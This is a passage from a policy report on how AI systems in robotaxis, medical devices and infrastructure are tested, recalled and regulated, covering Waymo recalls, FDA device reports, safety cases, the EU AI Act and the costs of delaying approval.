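The test period also has to include conditions in which the fault can appear. The latest recall notice lists incidents from 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If no car entered a closed lane in those weeks, the June repair would have passed even the 38-day test. Roadworks may have changed since then, and the November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, counting each closure once. For school buses, it would be the share of encounters in which the car waited until the bus had finished loading.

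Restricting where self-driving cars operate protects people sooner than a software repair does. NHTSA recorded that when Waymo found its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a remedy. With the freeway faults, the risk returned when Waymo lifted the limits before it had enough evidence about the repair.

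### Recalls and injury reports in medicine

A recall of a medical device can mean removing it from hospitals, updating its software or correcting its instructions. Lee and colleagues, in a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

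Early recalls suggest that ordinary use quickly exposes faults that testing missed. Many of these devices reached the market through a route that lets a maker show similarity to an existing product without running a clinical trial. A recall requires someone to notice a fault, so a device with no recalls may be safe, little used or poorly monitored.

Injury reports are even harder to interpret. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and individual doctors have none. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The scarcity of reports about the other 800 or so does not show that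 they were harmless, because a doctor who misses a tumour after a reassuring AI result may never learn that the software was wrong.

In a 2023 study, Lyell and colleagues read 266 such reports and separated device faults from problems in how people used the devices. Usage problems made up only 7% of the events but were about four times as likely as device faults to involve harm. Technical faults are often obvious, as when a scan fails, but staff who misunderstand a plausible result may act on it.

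In February 2026 Reuters reported on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021. In about the three years before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing at least ten injured patients. In two cases a surgeon allegedly damaged a major artery and the patient had a stroke.

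Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown an instrument in the wrong place. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any injury. It said the reports showed only that a TruDi system had been in use when something went wrong. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra.

Integra is right that such reports cannot establish a cause. A wrong position could come from the AI, a loose sensor or a poor match between the patient and the scan, and investigators would need the data from each operation to tell which. The rise in reports, from fewer than three a year to about 25, is also ambiguous. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. The ten reported injuries justify checking this, which someone with the sales figures and operation logs could do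 quickly.

### Infrastructure

No well-documented public investigation has found that a machine learning controller injured someone at a power, water or chemical plant. This is weak evidence of safety, because few plants let AI control equipment directly and accident reports may omit what kind of software was involved.

Accident investigations show how safeguards fail in conventional systems. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. The tank had a gauge for routine filling and a separate shut-off switch, as process engineers recommend. The gauge stuck, and staff had left the switch in a position that disabled it. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the preceding months, but nobody had treated this as a warning.

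### Reports, recalls and permits as safeguards

Accident investigations, incident reports and recalls follow a failure, so they protect only people affected later. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Under a 2025 amendment, they have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. The requirement covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything, even though such events are the best early warning.

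Violations by self-driving cars may go unrecorded unless other people notice them. Austin's school buses had cameras, and a driver filmed the car at the traffic break. A city without bus cameras might have the same number of violations and no record of them. When NHTSA opened its first school bus inquiry in October 2025, after a single incident, it reasoned that similar ones had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

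Even a complete list of incidents doesn't show how often a system fails, because it leaves out how many times the system faced the same situation. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 9.5% if Waymo's cars had met 200 stopped buses, but about 0.1% if they had met 20,000. NHTSA could ask companies to report how many stopped buses their cars meet, along with their mileage.

A recall works unusually fast on a robotaxi fleet because the company owns every car and can update them all within two weeks, whereas ordinary owners may ignore a recall letter for years. The manufacturer must also report on its progress for five years, in eight quarterly and three annual reports, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Those reports show how many vehicles have received the repair, but not whether it works. The manufacturer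 also usually decides when a fault counts as a safety defect. In the spring, eight weeks passed between the first freeway entry listed in Waymo's filing and the company's decision to hold a recall, although Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

When a regulator withdraws permission, the company no longer decides whether its cars keep driving. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways within days, while leaving them on city streets, because Waymo needs a state permit. The ban applied only in California, and Waymo's cars came off freeways in Phoenix, Austin and Miami only because the company chose to withdraw them. A ban can also lead to more deaths if passengers switch to more dangerous drivers. Nobody yet has the freeway crash figures to tell whether that is happening.

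## How the evidence is combined before a system is allowed into use

By the time an AI system is considered for approval, its developer may have test scores from several hospitals, results from a silent trial and an experiment with nurses, and a monitoring plan. None of these shows by itself that the system is safe enough, so engineers in many industries write a safety case to explain what the evidence shows as a whole.

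### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, railways after the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. Previously, regulators wrote detailed rules and checked that companies obeyed them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company explains how its system meets it. This suits technology that changes faster than rules can, but the company arguing that a system is safe usually also wants to sell it.

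*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm flags at least 80% of sepsis cases before staff suspect sepsis". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. The argument, which is easy to neglect, is the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a sensitivity of 85% at a university hospital supports a claim about a small rural hospital only if the patients and records are similar enough, and that similarity is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

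A good case also lists specific reasons each claim might be false, which engineers call defeaters. For each defeater, the team has to find evidence that removes the doubt, change the system, or record the doubt so that whoever approves the system knows about it.

### A short safety case for a sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital wants a sepsis alarm on its adult wards, where nurses already use a scoring chart to spot patients who are getting worse. The top claim might be that patients on these wards are at no greater risk with the alarm and the chart than with the chart alone. Unlike "the alarm is safe", this claim specifies the place, the patients and the comparison. The team then lists the ways the alarm could hurt someone and writes a smaller claim about each.

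| Claim | Main evidence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm flags enough patients before staff suspect sepsis | Tests on local records, then a silent trial | Few cases, and reviewers may disagree about who had sepsis |
| Staff respond sensibly to alerts | An experiment with some wrong alerts, then a pilot on two wards | Staff know that someone is watching them |
| Staff watch unflagged patients as closely as before | Logs of nurses' checks before and during the pilot | Habits may slip over years rather than weeks |
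| Staff will notice if the data feed breaks | Engineers deliberately delay or cut off each input | They can test only the faults they think of |
| The hospital will notice if the alarm gets worse | Daily counts of missing inputs and monthly checks against outcomes | Outcomes arrive late, and treatment changes them |

Even the first claim, which has the most numbers behind it, may be false. Suppose the alarm flagged 45 of 50 sepsis cases in the silent trial. The true figure could plausibly lie between 78% and 97%, but a more serious doubt is whether the alerts gave staff new information. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so the team should count only the alerts that came before any such order. If 20 of the 45 came afterwards, the alarm gave early warning in only 25 of 50 cases, and the claim of 80% is false. The team could then lower the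 claim, since an alarm that finds half the cases early may still be a worthwhile addition to the chart, or repair the model and run another silent trial.

The third claim is the easiest to forget, because the harm would occur when the alarm does not sound. A nurse who sees no alert may check a patient less often. Breast-screening readers showed a similar effect when they missed more of the cancers that an AI had left unmarked. A randomised trial would test the top claim directly, but the Kenyan trial showed that even 9,691 patients may be too few to give a clear answer.

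All five claims have to hold, so the hospital should be less confident in the whole case than in any part of it. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If the doubts are related, the combined doubt can be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Few hospitals could justify an estimate of 5% rather than 10% for any one branch, so the calculation is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that five fairly good arguments add up to a very good one. Separate pieces of evidence for the same claim strengthen each other only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If the same two doctors decided which patients had sepsis in both the stored records and the silent trial, the second test adds less evidence than it seems to.

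### UL 4600 and the BIG argument

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, first published in 2020 by the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, that sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover. Koopman was its main author. It has long lists of hazards and known mistakes, and the company has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An assessor independent of the developers then reviews the case. The standard doesn't include a driving test or set a required failure rate.

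The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true. In Tempe, Uber in effect claimed that a safety driver would handle emergencies. It could have tested that claim by measuring the share of each trip that drivers spent looking at the road. Uber already had the video, and footage of a driver looking away for a third of a trip would have shown that the claim was false before anyone died.

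Habli and colleagues developed the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument to connect the many partial arguments about AI. It has four linked parts. One covers ethics, including who benefits and who bears the risk. Another covers the whole system, including its monitors, fallbacks and staff. A third covers AI models trained for a specific job, and the fourth covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

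In one example, a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires, engineers identified two hazards and derived requirements from them. The fire service could miss a fire, or it could respond to one that doesn't exist. The satellite service must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, send an alert within three hours of the fire starting, and identify 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images. It must also not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The detection and false-alarm requirements are both needed because engineers could easily find more fires by accepting more false alarms, or reduce false alarms by missing more fires. The developers therefore know what the network has to achieve before they test it, but they have to justify the 95% figure separately.

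The system part also has to describe how people really work. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to begin and write the prescription later. An AI that waited for the prescription to appear on the computer would follow the official procedure but could delay an urgent drug.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into a safety case. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that there may be no agreed correct answer to test it against. A supplier may also update the model without telling the hospital, leaving it with a safety case for an older version.

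### When a safety case only confirms what its writers believe

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe.

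Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this is a predictable result of the method. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. Defeaters partly answer her objection, but a team may choose to list only the doubts it knows it can dispel. A reviewer whose job is to refute the argument is a better protection, as is stating in advance which result would make the company abandon a claim.

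Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and that industries adopt them because the approach seems sensible. Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare and a country usually introduces safety cases for a whole industry at once, along with other reforms. The best way to judge a safety case is by whether it exposed something its writers then had to fix.

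### Approving the future versions of a medical device

In the United States, the FDA normally reviews a medical device again if the maker wants to change it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve some changes in advance. The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan is optional and has three parts:

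1. The maker describes each planned change.
2. A protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, gives an example of a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The approved plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster if its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and just as accurate can go to hospitals without a new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs one because the plan didn't mention that change. Changes generally have to stay within the device's original purpose.

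Fixing the pass marks early stops a maker from lowering them after a disappointing result. The FDA asks makers to compare each change with the unmodified device. If each new version were instead compared with the last and allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive, the fifth update could be ten points worse than the original. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that an update to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing lung disease, had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

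Repeated testing makes it more likely that an update that is too weak will pass by luck. If each such update has a 5% chance of passing, a maker that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Makers should therefore record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and use new test cases.

Most makers haven't used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. A plan also doesn't by itself address drift, because it covers only changes the maker intends.

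### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that used generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess generative AI devices. The agency states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

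The paper sorts a device's functions along two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the first as how independently the device acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart trouble.
- It directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
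- It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes an action entirely by itself.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection is less dangerous than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. The FDA is also considering placing diagnostic tests and measurements higher on this axis, because users often cannot check them. A directive answer would still be just as directive if it included "talk to your doctor."

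In the earlier formula for expected harm, the first axis mostly corresponds to the share of errors that nobody catches, and the second to the harm per uncaught error. Neither axis covers how often the device is wrong or how many people use it. The FDA would need to consider those two factors separately, because a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to ten million people could do more total harm than a surgical tool used on a few hundred.

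Makers of medical software have usually tested it on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks the inputs and outputs of generative AI may vary too much for this to work. The agency is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests in place of exams and "clinical confirmation" in place of supervised practice. Clinical confirmation could range from a test on past cases or a silent trial to a randomised trial. Makers would test the finished product, and the supplier of the underlying model could file confidential information about that model with the FDA.

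The comparison with doctors has limits. In the Oxford experiment, models correctly answered medical exam questions about conditions that people using the models failed to identify, so the benchmark stage should count for much less than the clinical one. A bad model can also affect far more patients than a bad doctor, who sees a few thousand a year, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

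The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the agency's guidance has allowed this trade for years but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. That reluctance seems justified while monitoring is as weak as the injury reports and hospital programmes suggest. The trade is reasonable for a tool whose errors are visible and reversible, but much less reasonable for one that can wrongly reassure a patient who is having a stroke. MedTech Dive reports that a small FDA pilot, TEMPO, already exempts some digital health companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One of them offers therapy by phone with an AI voice.

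### What industry, hospitals and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would put the same device in the same place. It also wants the FDA to count the harm from sending people to hospital needlessly, as well as from failing to send them. The Chamber opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default, and an app that lists questions for the next appointment is indeed much safer than one that changes a dose. But a patient is usually less able than a clinician to recognise a wrong answer, and nobody may check it before the patient acts.

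Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

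An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices divided people in much the same way. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies preferred the existing rules. Neither vendors nor hospitals can do the monitoring alone, because a vendor can compare hundreds of hospitals but may not see what happened to their patients, and a hospital can't tell from its own patients whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere.

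The answers may take a long time to affect the rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the levels relate to existing device classes. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive.

### The EU's AI Act

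The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products that already need assessment by an outside body, including many medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act, such as triaging emergency patients or serving as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

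Makers of these systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust. After sale, makers must monitor its performance and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people to supervise them.

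None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. In 2026 it moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Medical devices already have to meet the EU's separate device law.

Two of the duties seem weaker than they first appear. The Act requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments give little reason to think that awareness prevents it. For the listed infrastructure uses, the maker checks its own compliance without an outside body. An American water company has even fewer obligations, because the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

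The Act treats updates much as the FDA does. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the maker specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

### Rules for self-driving vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle approval laws, which in Europe and many other countries follow UN regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Before the car is sold, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety processes and tests the car. If the driver hasn't responded ten seconds after a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely. This fallback is essential because some drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than 25 seconds to take over.

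A UN working party approved a broader text on automated driving in January 2026, for adoption that June. It covers vehicles with no driver and relies on a safety case. Assessors check the safety case along with the company's safety management and track and road tests. Manufacturers also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives, so the person in the car can't be prosecuted for the software's mistakes. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 and has brought forward permits for pilot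 taxi and bus services.

American federal law doesn't require approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags but don't include a general test of how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and order a recall afterwards. States decide who may operate on their roads, so a company may need detailed permits in one state and almost nothing in another.

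Britain's benchmark is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers. About 30% of American road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver, though drunk drivers account for only a small share of miles. Without drunk drivers, the death rate per mile would fall by nearly 30%. A car 10% safer than the average driver would therefore still be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

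### The case against waiting

A high standard of proof can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the United States allowed self-driving cars in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They assumed that the cars would be 75% safer by 2025 and 90% safer by 2040. They modelled hundreds of possible futures by varying how fast people adopted the cars, how fast the cars improved and how much people drove.

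Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures. In one, it saved about 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with about 580,000 from waiting for the 90% cars.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where such large differences come from. If D people die on the roads each year, self-driving cars cover a share s of all miles, and they reduce the death rate by a fraction e, then

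$$\text{lives saved per year} = D \times s \times e$$

If there are 40,000 road deaths a year, and the early cars are 10% safer and cover 5% of miles, they save 200 lives a year, or 2,000 in a decade. Later cars that are 90% safer and cover half of all miles save 18,000 a year. If early release brings those later cars into wide use five years sooner, it saves another 90,000 lives. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the assumption that releasing imperfect cars makes good, widely used ones arrive sooner.

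### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the cars are 10% safer when released, but nobody could know that on the day. By the formula used earlier for a 20% improvement, a test with an 80% chance of confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need 245 years. If the cars were instead 20% more dangerous, the first decade in the example above would bring 4,000 extra deaths instead of saving 2,000 lives. Counting only that decade, early release saves lives on average only if the chance that the cars are safer is above two in three.

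Systems don't automatically improve with use either. Waymo's August 2025 software introduced the school bus fault, and four hospital models that nobody maintained got steadily worse. A serious accident can also delay the technology, as it did at Cruise.

The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. Suppose 100 road deaths would normally include 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians. If self-driving cars cut deaths in vehicles to 60 but raised pedestrian deaths to 30, the total would fall by 10%, as in the model, while pedestrian deaths rose by 50%. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test and got nothing from it. Koopman argues that a lower total is not enough if a company shifts risk onto vulnerable people or its cars drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. The ethics part of the BIG argument similarly requires that no group bear the risks without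 any of the benefits.

These objections are strongest against selling millions of barely tested cars at once. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 50 million miles annually. Human drivers covering the same mileage would cause about one death every two years, so even if the cars were twice as dangerous, they would cause roughly one extra death every two years. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would also have nearly 190 injury crashes a year, so regulators could tell within months whether the cars were much better or much worse. They could let the fleet grow as that evidence came in, with separate limits for harm to pedestrians, cyclists and road workers.
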